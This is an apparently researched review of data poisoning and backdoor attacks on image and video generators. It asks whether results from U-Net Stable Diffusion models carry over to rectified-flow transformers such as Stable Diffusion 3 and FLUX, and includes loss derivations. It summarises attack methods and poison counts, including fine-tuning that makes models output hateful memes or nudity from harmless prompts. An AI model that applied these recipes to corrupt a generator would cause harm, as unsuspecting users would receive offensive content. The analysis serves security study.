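# Do data-poisoning results from U-Net image generators hold for transformer, rectified-flow and video generators?

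## Poisoning, backdoors and how image and video generators are built

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, many of them taken from the public web. Users often fine-tune it, which means training it further on small collections of their own. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the model's behaviour by inserting chosen examples into its training or fine-tuning data. In the worst cases, the model then produces an explicit, hateful or disturbing picture from a harmless prompt.

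Poisoned examples are either mismatched or matched pairs of images and captions. In a mismatched pair, the caption does not describe the image; for example, a violent picture might be captioned "a dog on a beach". In a matched pair, the caption accurately describes the visible image, and the harm comes from the attacker's choice of images or from a detail that recurs in all of them.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a word or an unusual character. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou et al., 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks on image generators, describes a backdoored model as one that performs normally on clean inputs and produces malicious content when the trigger is present. Poisoning is one way to put a backdoor into a model, but it does not always create a backdoor in the strict sense. If an attacker corrupts a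 model's output for the word "dog" for all users, the behaviour will soon be noticed because people type that word every day.

Most experiments on poisoned image generators used the early Stable Diffusion models, released from 2022 onwards. Generators built since 2024 differ from them in the network that makes the picture, the training objective, the networks that encode the prompt, and the training captions. Whether an older finding still holds depends on which of these the attack exploits.

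### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out the design behind Stable Diffusion. The design saves computation mainly by working on a compressed version of the image. Developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks, to compress an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and to restore it. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion uses a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

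A text encoder splits a prompt such as "a dog on a beach" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector for each. Rombach and colleagues trained their encoder together with the rest of the generator. Stable Diffusion instead uses a pretrained encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and keeps it frozen, so training the generator doesn't change the encoder.

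The picture begins as a grid of random noise. The denoiser, here a U-Net, receives this grid together with the step number and the text vectors, and estimates how much of each number is noise. A U-Net is a convolutional network: it processes the grid in small neighbourhoods, shrinks it through several resolutions and expands it again. The prompt enters at intermediate layers through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

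Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image grid, while the keys K and values V come from the text vectors; d is the length of each query and key vector. For each position in the image, the layer scores every token of the prompt and adds in a mixture of the values weighted by those scores, so the region where an animal is forming can draw heavily on "dog". The text vectors influence the image at every step but stay as the encoder produced them.

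A sampling procedure then removes part of the estimated noise and feeds the cleaner grid back into the U-Net. This cycle usually repeats tens of times. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

Training uses the same parts in a different order. The developers take a captioned image, compress it, add a known amount of noise and ask the U-Net to estimate what they added. The quantity they minimise is

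L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the true noise, z_t the noisy latent at step t, y the caption, τ(y) its text vectors and ε_θ the U-Net's estimate. No term in this formula tests whether y describes the picture. If enough images with the caption "dog" show something else, the U-Net lowers its loss by learning to produce something else for "dog". Mismatched poisoning needs no further weakness than that.

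### The same prompt through Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX

Newer generators still denoise a compressed grid repeatedly and then decode it, but almost everything else in the design has changed. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer design that became Stable Diffusion 3.

"A dog on a beach" now goes through three frozen text encoders: two CLIP models of different sizes and the encoder of T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. The T5 encoder has 4.7 billion parameters. The generator joins a summary vector from each CLIP model into one list of 2,048 numbers, which adjusts the processing in every block of the denoiser. It also keeps the token-by-token vectors as a sequence of 154 positions, 77 from CLIP and 77 from T5.

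A diffusion transformer, a denoiser made of the same kind of blocks as a language model, replaces the U-Net. It cuts the latent grid into patches of two by two cells and treats each patch as a token. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that gives 4,096 image tokens, which the transformer joins with the 154 text tokens in one sequence. Text and image tokens have separate weights but share the attention operation, so every token can draw on every other. Here text and image influence each other, so the vectors for "dog" change from block to block in response to the partly denoised image.

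Rectified flow also changes the training objective. The denoiser learns to predict the velocity along a straight path between noise and data, whereas the older objective trained it to predict the noise. Sampling still takes repeated small steps.

The last change is to the captions, before training starts. Web captions tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the composition and any written text in the image. Esser and colleagues used CogVLM, a model that describes images, to write new captions, and trained on an even mix of these and the originals. They kept the originals because training only on machine-written captions may cause a generator to forget concepts the captioning model does not recognize. If an attacker poisons a caption, the denoiser may therefore train on either that caption or CogVLM's replacement.

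These changes arrived together, so if an attack fails on Stable Diffusion 3, any of them could be the reason. They can be separated in principle. Esser and colleagues also trained a transformer that kept cross-attention, and it performed better than a hybrid of transformer and U-Net but worse than their joint design. A model can therefore have a transformer denoiser without a two-way exchange between text and image, and findings about one of these properties may not hold for the other.

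FLUX is the model family of Black Forest Labs, whose staff includes many of the people who wrote the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes FLUX.1 as a rectified-flow transformer with two types of block. It begins with double-stream blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image as Stable Diffusion 3 does, followed by single-stream blocks, which apply one set of weights to both. *ReFlex* (2025), a method for editing images with such models, counts 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks, so text and image share weights in two thirds of the blocks. At the end, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the rest.

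FLUX.1 used two text encoders, CLIP and T5. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) went back to a single, far larger encoder, a Mistral vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. *Welcome FLUX.2* (Xu, Gu and colleagues) describes how the generator represents the prompt by stacking outputs from several of that model's intermediate layers.

A video generator applies the same process to a block of frames. In a preliminary experiment with clips of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels, Esser and colleagues started from the weights of their image model. They grouped frames in pairs, so that each token covered a small patch of space and a short stretch of time, and added an attention operation that let every token draw on tokens from the whole clip. Earlier video generators extended a U-Net in a comparable way, by adding layers for time between the existing ones. The newest designs include video from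 the start. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) presents a single flow-matching model (rectified flow is a form of flow matching) that was trained on images, video and audio together and makes clips of up to 20 seconds. A video model built from a poisoned image model could inherit the effects of the poisoning, while a jointly trained model gives an attacker a single pool of training data to target.

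### Representative generators up to late 2026

A dash in the table makes no claim either way.

| Generator | Denoiser | Objective | Text encoders | Captions | Main description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL | U-Net with cross-attention | mostly noise prediction | one CLIP encoder; two in XL | original web captions (1 and 2) | Rombach and colleagues, for the design |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | transformer, separate weights for text and image, up to 8 billion parameters | rectified flow | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL, all frozen | half original, half by CogVLM | Esser and colleagues |
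| FLUX.1 (2024) | transformer, double-stream then single-stream blocks | rectified flow | CLIP and T5 | – | Batifol and colleagues |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (2025) | transformer, 32 billion parameters | rectified flow | one vision-language model, 24 billion parameters | – | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX 3 (2026) | one model for images, video and audio | flow matching | – | – | Black Forest Labs |

The captions column has less information towards the bottom, which limits what outsiders can test. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs can repeat the original training of a FLUX model with poison added, but outsiders can fine-tune the released weights on poisoned data, which imitates one real situation quite well. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a small open-weights model of 5.6 billion parameters, with a base version meant for fine-tuning. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026)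 invites businesses to license weights and fine-tune them on their own data. Each business's training set is much smaller than the original one, so a handful of bad examples makes up a larger share of it.

### Three attackers

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, traces backdoors to weak control over training, for instance when a developer trains on a poisoned dataset or adopts a backdoored model from a third party. These two routes cover three kinds of attacker with very different powers.

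The weakest attacker only plants data, by publishing images and captions where a developer may collect them. The developer chooses the loss, the learning rate and the length of training, and the developer's code generates the random noise that training adds to each image. The developer's filters may also delete the planted images, and a captioning model may rewrite their captions.

A stronger attacker fine-tunes the model and releases it for download. This attacker controls how much of the data is poisoned and can change the training objective. Lin and colleagues describe the attacks in their benchmark with one formula. Some of its terms pull the output towards the attacker's target when the trigger is present, and another keeps the model close to the clean original on ordinary prompts. Someone who only plants data cannot add that last term, because it compares two models during training.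 Some attacks in the benchmark put the trigger in the starting noise, which such an attacker cannot control either.

In weight tampering, an attacker edits or retrains a component directly instead of poisoning the data someone else trains on. The attacker might rewrite the matrices that produce K and V in the cross-attention layers, or retrain only the text encoder, without showing the denoiser any images. As with the previous attack, victims are exposed when they install a model or component from an untrustworthy source.

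Papers often report all three as backdoor attacks, but the success of one is usually not evidence that the others would succeed. A tampered model proves that some setting of the weights produces the bad behaviour, but not that ordinary training on a partly poisoned dataset would reach that setting. For Stable Diffusion 3, for example, Esser and colleagues computed the outputs of the frozen text encoders once, before training, and stored them. Poisoned captions can change what the denoiser does with those outputs, but they cannot alter the encoders. An attack that works by corrupting an encoder is therefore no evidence about the effect of planted data on such a model, however high its success rate.

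A safer inference is that if planted data alone can corrupt a given model, someone who controls the fine-tuning can do the same with the same data and settings. This inference does not extend to direct edits, which depend on the model having particular components. For example, a method that rewrites cross-attention matrices cannot work on a model without cross-attention. One attacker's failure is also poor evidence that others will fail. Filters that stop planted images, for instance, do not protect a user who downloads a corrupted file after training.

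### How experimenters measure an attack

The attack success rate is the percentage of test generations that show the attacker's intended content. It depends on who or what judges each image, so rates from different judges are not comparable. Lin and colleagues report separate rates for a conventional image classifier and for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they ask about each image. The rate also needs a baseline, because a clean model will sometimes produce the same content, or the judge will wrongly detect it.

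The amount of poison can be measured in two ways. Lin and colleagues use the poisoning ratio, the proportion of the whole training set that is poisoned. The poisoned share, the fraction of examples with a given caption or concept that are poisoned, is often more informative. Suppose that 400 of a million training images have captions that mention a rare breed of dog, and that 100 of those 400 are poisoned. The poisoning ratio is only 0.01 per cent, but the poisoned share for that breed is 25 per cent.

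CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors of equal length, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which some papers multiply by a constant. Backdoor studies use the score in two ways. Lin and colleagues distinguish a target CLIP score, which measures how well the output matches what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, from a benign CLIP score, which measures how well the output matches the prompt on clean inputs. An attack that works and is hard to notice scores high on both.

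Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how far a set of generated images departs from a set of real ones. An image-recognition network, in the standard version one called Inception, turns every picture into a vector of features. For each set one computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these vectors, and then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

with r for real and g for generated; lower is better. The value depends on the feature network and on the number of images. Esser and colleagues, for example, used CLIP features and 1,000 samples per setting, so their figures do not belong beside those of a paper that uses Inception and many thousands.

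Models with nearly identical CLIP scores can also have very different FIDs. Two of the rectified-flow variants that Esser and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had CLIP scores of 0.254 and 0.253 but FIDs of 114.26 and 44.39. Poisoning experiments use FID mainly to check whether the attack has damaged ordinary output. A good FID doesn't show that a model is safe, because the prompts used to compute it normally contain no trigger.

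## What was found in U-Net Stable Diffusion models

The data-poisoning results come mainly from three studies first posted in 2023. All three used generators with a U-Net denoiser, but they differed greatly in what the attacker could do, and only one tested the effect of planted data alone.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, tried to make a model draw hateful memes in response to innocent prompts such as "a photo of a cat". They assume an attacker who fully controls the fine-tuning, then uploads the model to a public platform or delivers it to a client who commissioned the training. For each of four memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature called Happy Merchant, they collected close variants from an archive of posts on the web forum 4chan, gave every picture the same harmless caption and fine-tuned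 Stable Diffusion 2 on them. This is the simplest form of mismatched image-caption pairs. The attack uses no trigger, so anyone who asks the model for a cat gets the meme.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied the weakest kind of attacker, who only plants data. They also had a different purpose, which was to give artists and publishers a deterrent against companies that scrape pictures without permission. The attack therefore affects every user who prompts with the targeted word. After an attack on "car", for example, Stable Diffusion XL draws cows. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images. They also continued training three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, another open U-Net generator) on 100,000 new captioned images each, as companies do when they update a model.

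Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, planted what are strictly backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Depending on the backdoor, a trigger in the prompt makes the model add a small fixed picture in one corner, draw a cat instead of the requested dog, or change the style of the whole image, for example to watercolour. The attacker runs the training and changes its loss function, although the title mentions only data poisoning.

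### How many poisoned examples it took

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 5, 10, 20 or 50 poisoned images. They scored each model by generating 100 images from the prompt and averaging their cosine similarity to the target meme, using embeddings from the BLIP image encoder. Happy Merchant scored 77.31 per cent with only five poisoned images and 81.34 per cent at best. Pepe the Frog needed more images. With five, it scored 52.85 per cent, and the outputs were a mixture of realistic cats and cartoon-like cats. With 20 poisoned images, all four memes appeared clearly in the outputs.

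These percentages are similarity scores, not success rates, and even unrelated pictures can score well above zero. When Wu and colleagues used the same encoder to compare the clean model's pictures of cats with its pictures of trucks, the average similarity was 60.49 per cent. A score of 52.85 is therefore weak evidence of resemblance, but the sample pictures suggest that a score near 80 does correspond to a recognisable meme.

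The basic attack uses only five poison images, but they make up the entire fine-tuning set. The model trains on them many times, with no correctly captioned cat pictures to offset the memes. Wu and colleagues used an ordinary fine-tuning procedure, so in principle the attack needs no special control over the loss. But an attacker who can only plant data would need a victim who fine-tunes on a tiny collection made up almost entirely of the attacker's images.

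Shan and colleagues argue that even an enormous training set contains relatively few examples of any single concept, so an attacker who wants to change one word has to outweigh only the clean examples that bear on it. They counted how often each noun appears in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images. "Dog" appears with 0.1 per cent of the images and "fantasy" with 0.04 per cent. More than 92 per cent of the nouns appear with fewer than 0.04 per cent of the images, or 240,000. Counting related words as well (such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog") raises the figures, sometimes a lot. "Portrait" goes from 0.17 to 3.28 per cent, but over 92 per cent of the nouns stay below 0.2 per cent.

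The first attack used mismatched pairs, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs, to target 121 objects and art styles. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean examples related to each concept. Adding 500 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 77 per cent according to a CLIP classifier and 82 per cent according to human raters, and adding 1,000 raised these rates to 92 and 98 per cent. The pretrained models were harder to poison because they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related examples. They needed 750 mismatched pairs in the update to reach a success rate of 85 per cent, and 1,000 to exceed 90 per cent. Art styles were easier to poison than objects, perhaps because a style fills the whole image and an object only part of it.

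The optimised version of the attack needs far fewer samples. Shan and colleagues start from a real photograph of a dog with a true caption and alter its pixels so slightly that the pair still looks matched to a person, but a generator's image encoder gives the photograph nearly the same features as a picture of a cat. They also choose captions and target pictures whose effects on the model reinforce each other, because ordinary training images vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. About 50 such samples gave success rates of 70 to 80 per cent, and 100 samples gave 85 per cent on Stable Diffusion XL. The abstract's claim that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" a prompt in that model is rather stronger than these figures support.

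In the classifier test, an attack counts as successful when CLIP assigns the image to any concept other than the one in the prompt. In the human test, it counts as successful when raters find that the prompt describes the image badly. Both tests measure how often the model fails to depict the prompted concept, whether or not the attacker's chosen substitute appears. CLIP also assigns up to 8 per cent of images from clean models to a concept other than the one in the prompt.

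If the 100,000 pairs in an update had the same mix as the original training data, only about 160 of them concerned the average target, so 100 poisoned samples would make up more than a third of the new material on that concept. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned samples needed grew in proportion to the amount of related clean data, averaging about 2 per cent of it. At that ratio, poisoning a concept with 986,000 clean examples would take nearly 20,000 samples. Shan and colleagues did not train a model of that size from scratch, so it is unknown whether the ratio holds at that scale.

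A developer can look for mismatched pairs by checking whether captions fit their images. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the earlier backdoors as largely dependent on such pairs, and proposes one that uses matched pairs. Wu and colleagues had already found that false captions are not essential. When they captioned Pepe the Frog as a "cartoon frog", which is close to the truth, five images gave a similarity of 84.86 per cent, compared with 49.32 per cent when the caption was "dog". However, this approach limits the attacker to prompts that roughly fit the image, and fewer people ask for cartoon frogs than for dogs.

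### Spread to other prompts

After Wu and colleagues poisoned a model on "cat", it also drew the Happy Merchant meme when asked for a dog, and its trucks and airplanes had features of the meme. The researchers call these side effects and consider them a problem for the attacker, because a company that tests the model with a few ordinary prompts will notice them.

To explain the pattern, they estimated how similarly the model represents two concepts by generating 100 images of each with the clean model and comparing the images with BLIP. Dogs were the most similar to cats and trucks the least, and the side effects weakened in the same order. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three untargeted concepts for each poisoned one, all tested with short prompts of the form "a photo of a dog".

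Shan and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale. They sorted about 2,000 concepts by the distance of their text vectors from the poisoned concept's, and recorded how often Stable Diffusion XL failed to draw each one.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 samples | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
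| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" therefore ruins images of "puppy" and "husky" nearly as thoroughly as images of "dog", and a user cannot avoid the damage by rewording the prompt. But the error rate in the last row, which covers 96 per cent of the concepts, is no higher than that of a clean model.

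The likeliest reason that trucks and airplanes suffered in the other study is again the clean data. Shan and colleagues mixed their poison with 100,000 ordinary pairs, so the model kept learning what a truck looks like, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on memes alone. In a follow-up that fits this explanation, Wu and colleagues added a single correctly captioned photograph of a dog to the 20 memes. The model went back to drawing normal dogs, trucks and airplanes, while "cat" still produced the meme. Ten pictures of a cartoon automobile did not have this effect, and prompts for a dog still gave pictures with a similarity of 80.16 per cent to Happy Merchant, against 81.19 per cent for the cat prompts. The protection from a clean example apparently extends to concepts close in meaning, as does the damage from a poisoned one.

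Poisoning one concept can also damage a related concept whose text vector is far away. After an attack on "fantasy art", Stable Diffusion XL also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", but it could still imitate Van Gogh. Whelan is a fantasy artist, though his name is far from "fantasy art" in the encoder's space. The model had presumably learned the connection from images and captions that featured both.

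When the trigger is present, a backdoor can spread to related words in a similar way. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to draw cats for prompts that contain the trigger and the word "dog". When they used the trigger with "puppy", a word missing from the poisoned captions, the model drew a kitten. It had learned something closer to "turn dogs into cats" than a rule about one word, and it kept the animal's age. The text encoder at least partly determines which words are treated as related, so a backdoor could spread to different words in a generator with different encoders.

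### The quality of ordinary pictures

The basic attack by Wu and colleagues seriously damaged the model. They generated images for 2,000 captions from MS COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance between these images and the real ones. The clean model scored 40.404. After fine-tuning on 20 images of Happy Merchant under the caption for "cat", the score worsened to 91.853, and with "dog" as the target it was 84.680. More poison did more damage. In one series, the score rose from 46.80 with five images to 160.26 with 50.

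Most of this was avoidable. The one clean photograph of a dog lowered the score for Happy Merchant from 91.853 to 49.375 and brought the scores for the other three memes within about 2.2 points of the clean model's. With five poisoned images, a nearly true caption and one clean picture, the scores for all four memes were within about 1.5 points of the clean model's. The attack lost little strength. Anyone who runs the fine-tuning can add such a picture, and someone else's large training set already contains clean pictures.

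Shan and colleagues tested how many separate attacks it takes to make a model fail generally. A clean Stable Diffusion XL scored 15.0, where higher is worse. With 100 samples per poisoned concept, the score rose to 28.5 at 100 concepts, 39.6 at 250 and 47.4 at 500, close to the 49.4 of a program that outputs random noise. By then the model could no longer draw "a person". However, poisoning even 250 concepts means adding 25,000 samples to an update with 100,000 clean pairs, so this result describes a mass campaign, not a few bad files. Two attacks on unrelated words also worked together in one model. After it was trained to produce cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art", a prompt with both terms produced an impressionist cat.

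Zhai and colleagues kept ordinary output intact by building that goal into the training. Their loss has the form

L = λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_clean, with L_clean = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

In this formula, c is the text vectors of a normal caption, ε̂ is the noise estimate from a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the balance between the loss terms. For the object and style backdoors, the first term also uses the frozen copy. In the object backdoor, the model being trained receives "dog" with the trigger and learns to match the frozen copy's noise estimate for "cat". This backdoor needed only 500 captioned images, 250 of each animal.

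The clean model scored 12.97 on Fréchet Inception Distance, and the backdoored ones scored between 12.75 and 13.44. These scores are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who used 2,000 captions where Zhai and colleagues used 10,000. According to classifiers that Zhai and colleagues trained, the patch in the corner appeared in 88.5 to 98.8 per cent of images, depending on the patch. The model drew cats instead of dogs in 65.8 per cent of images and bicycles instead of motorbikes in 73.0 per cent, and the rates for the three styles ranged from 60.1 to 75.7 per cent. The model learned the patch in a quarter of the training steps it needed for the object swaps and the styles.

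Zhai and colleagues also ran the patch attack without control of the loss, using poisoned data but no L_clean term. It worked, but at every setting they tried it reproduced the patch less accurately and harmed ordinary pictures more than the version with L_clean. When they used common words as the trigger, poisoning alone also made the patch appear for prompts that contained only some of those words. They had to change the L_clean term to stop this.

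In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues repeated these attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GPT-4o as the judge. The patch attack succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases and the black-and-white style attack in 91.3 per cent, but the attack that replaced dogs with cats succeeded in only 40.3 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to plant when its target doesn't conflict with the rest of the prompt. A patch or a style can be added to a picture of a dog, but a cat has to replace the dog. They also tested BiBadDiff, which poisons part of a dataset without changing the training procedure. Its patch appeared in only 34.1 per cent of cases, and its Fréchet Inception Distance was 105.2, against 21.34 for the patch attack by Zhai and colleagues. Lin and colleagues think the cause may be their prompts, which were longer and more varied than the "a photo of a ..." template in the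 original tests of BiBadDiff. If so, other success rates measured with template prompts may not hold for more varied prompts either. This concern applies less to Nightshade, because Shan and colleagues tried more than 300 varied prompts per concept and still found success rates of 89 to 91 per cent.

### Later training on clean data

Companies often train a downloaded model further before they use it. In these studies, the poisoning mostly survived further training. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then continued training it on 200,000 clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded in 84 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car. The model learned to draw the car, but when they asked for a cat, it still produced images with over 75 per cent similarity to Happy Merchant.

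The patch backdoor of Zhai and colleagues also survived 10,000 further steps of normal fine-tuning. It disappeared quickly only when they fine-tuned on ordinary pictures whose captions contained the trigger in its original position. To do this, a defender must already know the trigger and its position.

### Hateful and sexual content

Two of the three studies used harmless targets (cows, cats, patches and watercolours). The standard training loss does not distinguish a cow from a nude, so there is good reason to expect harmful targets to behave the same way, but the direct evidence for this is much more limited.

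Most of the findings concern hateful memes. Besides their main experiments, Wu and colleagues ran their attack with the added clean picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1, and the BLIP similarity to the Happy Merchant meme was 82.37, 80.93 and 79.70 per cent, respectively. The results barely changed when prompts asked for a photo, an image or a picture of a cat. No people judged the results. A high BLIP score means that the pictures resemble the meme, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether members of the targeted group would find them offensive.

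The paper reports only one test on sexual content, in which the model was fine-tuned to produce naked women for "a photo of a cat". It shows a few of the outputs, which are as intended, along with normal dogs for "a photo of a dog". It gives no similarity score, Fréchet Inception Distance or count of how often the attack worked. The test shows that a few explicit images can teach this to a model whose developers had filtered its original training data for such content. It doesn't show how reliable the attack is, or whether nudity takes more or fewer samples than a meme.

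Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned the training data of a ControlNet, an add-on network that lets a user steer a generator with a second image such as an outline, a depth map or a pose. Each poisoned example paired an explicit picture with a control image that contained a subtle trigger. They report a high attack success rate, with normal results for clean inputs. This supports the idea that explicit targets are as learnable as others, but the model learned to connect them with a trigger in the control image, not in the prompt.

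Two findings also suggest that results will differ between targets. The four memes were not equally easy to teach, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to learn their features. An explicit picture in response to "a photo of a cat" is a replacement, and replacements did worst of the target types when Lin and colleagues repeated the backdoors of Zhai and colleagues.

### The claims to test

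Wu and colleagues expect their attack to work on closed commercial models because these also turn a prompt into vectors that guide the image. Zhai and colleagues say their method applies to any diffusion model that generates from a condition such as a prompt. Neither group tested this outside Stable Diffusion. Shan and colleagues tested transfer between four models, preparing the poison with one and training another on it. Success rates were between 72 and 90 per cent, but all four models have U-Nets.

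Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also turn prompts into vectors that guide the image, so the general argument covers them. It does not predict how much poison they need or what else would change. Four more specific claims can be tested:

1. A small number of poisoned samples is enough. For planted data, this means about 100 optimised samples or 1,000 plain mismatched pairs in an update of 100,000. The figures of 5 to 20 belong to an attacker who picks the whole fine-tuning set.
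2. The effect spreads to prompts with related meanings and fades with distance, provided that the training also includes ordinary data.
3. Ordinary pictures can keep their quality. The best evidence comes from attackers who control the training, either through an added loss term or through a well-chosen clean example.
4. Explicit content behaves like any other target. There are measurements for hateful memes, but for sexual content in answer to a harmless prompt there are only sample pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.

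## Does the rectified-flow objective change what poisoned data does?

The training objective is the easiest of the new features to analyse theoretically. Both the old objective and rectified flow minimise a squared error, so we can work out what a perfect network would learn from partly poisoned data. Under either objective, it would generate poisoned pictures for each caption exactly as often as they appeared with that caption in training. Real networks are not perfect, and few experiments have tested poisoning under rectified flow.

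### The two losses

Let x_0 be a compressed training image, ε random noise of the same size and c the caption. Rectified flow mixes image and noise along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

At t = 0 this is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The velocity along the line, meaning the rate at which x_t changes as t grows, is ε − x_0 everywhere. The network v_θ receives x_t, t and c, and training minimises

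L_flow = E ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖²

In the same notation, the older noise-prediction loss is:

L_noise = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²

At each step, a rectified-flow sampler subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity. Video models such as Open-Sora also use the rectified-flow objective. *LTX-Video* (2025), a paper on another video generator, attributes the switch from predicting noise to predicting velocity to the fact that noise is harder to predict at some values of t than at others.

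The two targets contain the same information. Anyone who knows x_t and t can convert one into the other with ε = x_t + (1 − t)·v, so an error in the velocity is the error in the noise divided by 1 − t:

‖v_θ − v‖² = ‖ε_θ − ε‖² / (1 − t)²

On the straight path, the flow loss is the noise-prediction loss with a different weight on each time step. Esser and colleagues derive this relation for general paths. They note that a weight that depends only on time does not change the optimum, although it may affect how training reaches it.

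### The best prediction for a poisoned caption

Let p be the share of pictures with a given caption that are poisoned. If 900 pictures of dogs and 100 pictures of something else all have the caption "a photo of a dog", p is 10 per cent.

When a network minimises a squared error, its best prediction is the average of the possible targets. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) gives this optimum as the expected velocity at a given noisy image, and distinguishes it from the velocity that a trained network really predicts. With a caption added, it is

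v*(x, t, c) = E[ε − x_0 | x_t = x, c]

Let f_t(x) be the probability density of noisy images made from the clean examples of the caption, and g_t(x) the density of those made from the poisoned ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given noisy image x came from a poisoned example is

w(x, t) = p·g_t(x) / [(1 − p)·f_t(x) + p·g_t(x)]

and the best velocity is the average

v* = (1 − w)·v_clean + w·v_poisoned

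where v_clean and v_poisoned are the best velocities for each group alone. At t = 1 both groups have turned into the same random noise. The densities f and g are then equal and cancel, which leaves w = p. Nothing in pure noise indicates which group it came from, so the network can only go by the proportions in the training data.

This average doesn't normally produce a blend of a dog and something else, because w changes as the noise decreases. Suppose that a picture is a single number, −1 for every correct picture and +1 for every mismatched one, and that p is 10 per cent. At the start, w is also 10 per cent. At the centre of the poisoned group, it rises to 10.2 per cent at t = 0.9, 45 per cent at t = 0.5 and almost 100 per cent at t = 0.2. At the centre of the clean group, it falls towards zero. Each sample therefore ends in one group or the other. In this example, the starting noise determines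 which. Values above about 1.28, the highest tenth, end at +1, and the rest end at −1.

The sampler needs enough steps. If it covered the whole distance in one step, it would use only the first velocity, and every sample would land on −0.8, the average of the training pictures.

The frequency of exactly p holds for real images too. As t changes, probability moves around but none appears or disappears, so each group alone obeys a continuity equation:

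∂f_t/∂t = −∇·(f_t·v_clean) and ∂g_t/∂t = −∇·(g_t·v_poisoned)

Multiply the first by 1 − p and the second by p, add them, and write q_t for the mixture (1 − p)·f_t + p·g_t. The definition of w then gives

∂q_t/∂t = −∇·(q_t·v*)

So a sampler that follows v* exactly from noise back to t = 0 draws from the full training distribution for that caption, in which a fraction p of the pictures are poisoned.

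A perfect noise predictor gives the same result, because its best estimate is (1 − w)·ε_clean + w·ε_poisoned, with the same w, and the conversion formula above turns this into v*. Older Stable Diffusion models follow a curved path, on which the squares of the two mixing coefficients sum to one. The curve affects how quickly w changes, but not the final distribution. In practice, a badly chosen path can create a mismatch between training and sampling, which Esser and colleagues link to faults such as grey images.

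With 900 correct and 100 mismatched pairs, about 100 in every 1,000 generations should therefore be wrong under both objectives. Suppose the attacker adds an unusual character to the captions of the 100 mismatched pairs. The ordinary caption then has 900 clean examples and no poisoned ones, so p is zero. The caption with the trigger has 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, so p is 100 per cent and w equals 1 at every step. Ordinary prompts always produce dogs, and prompts with the trigger never do, although the number of poisoned files and their fraction of the whole dataset haven't changed. In Wu and colleagues' five-image attack, p is also 100 per cent.

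*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion less formally. It calls trigger and prompt attacks "conceptually portable" between diffusion and flow-based models, because both use the prompt to guide generation. Neither argument covers how quickly a real network learns the poisoned behavior.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

A model that perfectly minimised the objective on a finite dataset would only reproduce its training images. Useful generators don't fit their data nearly that closely. Fine-tuning also starts from weights already trained on many clean images of dogs, which still influence the output even when the new data contains none of them. A short fine-tuning run may therefore produce a smaller fraction of poisoned pictures than p.

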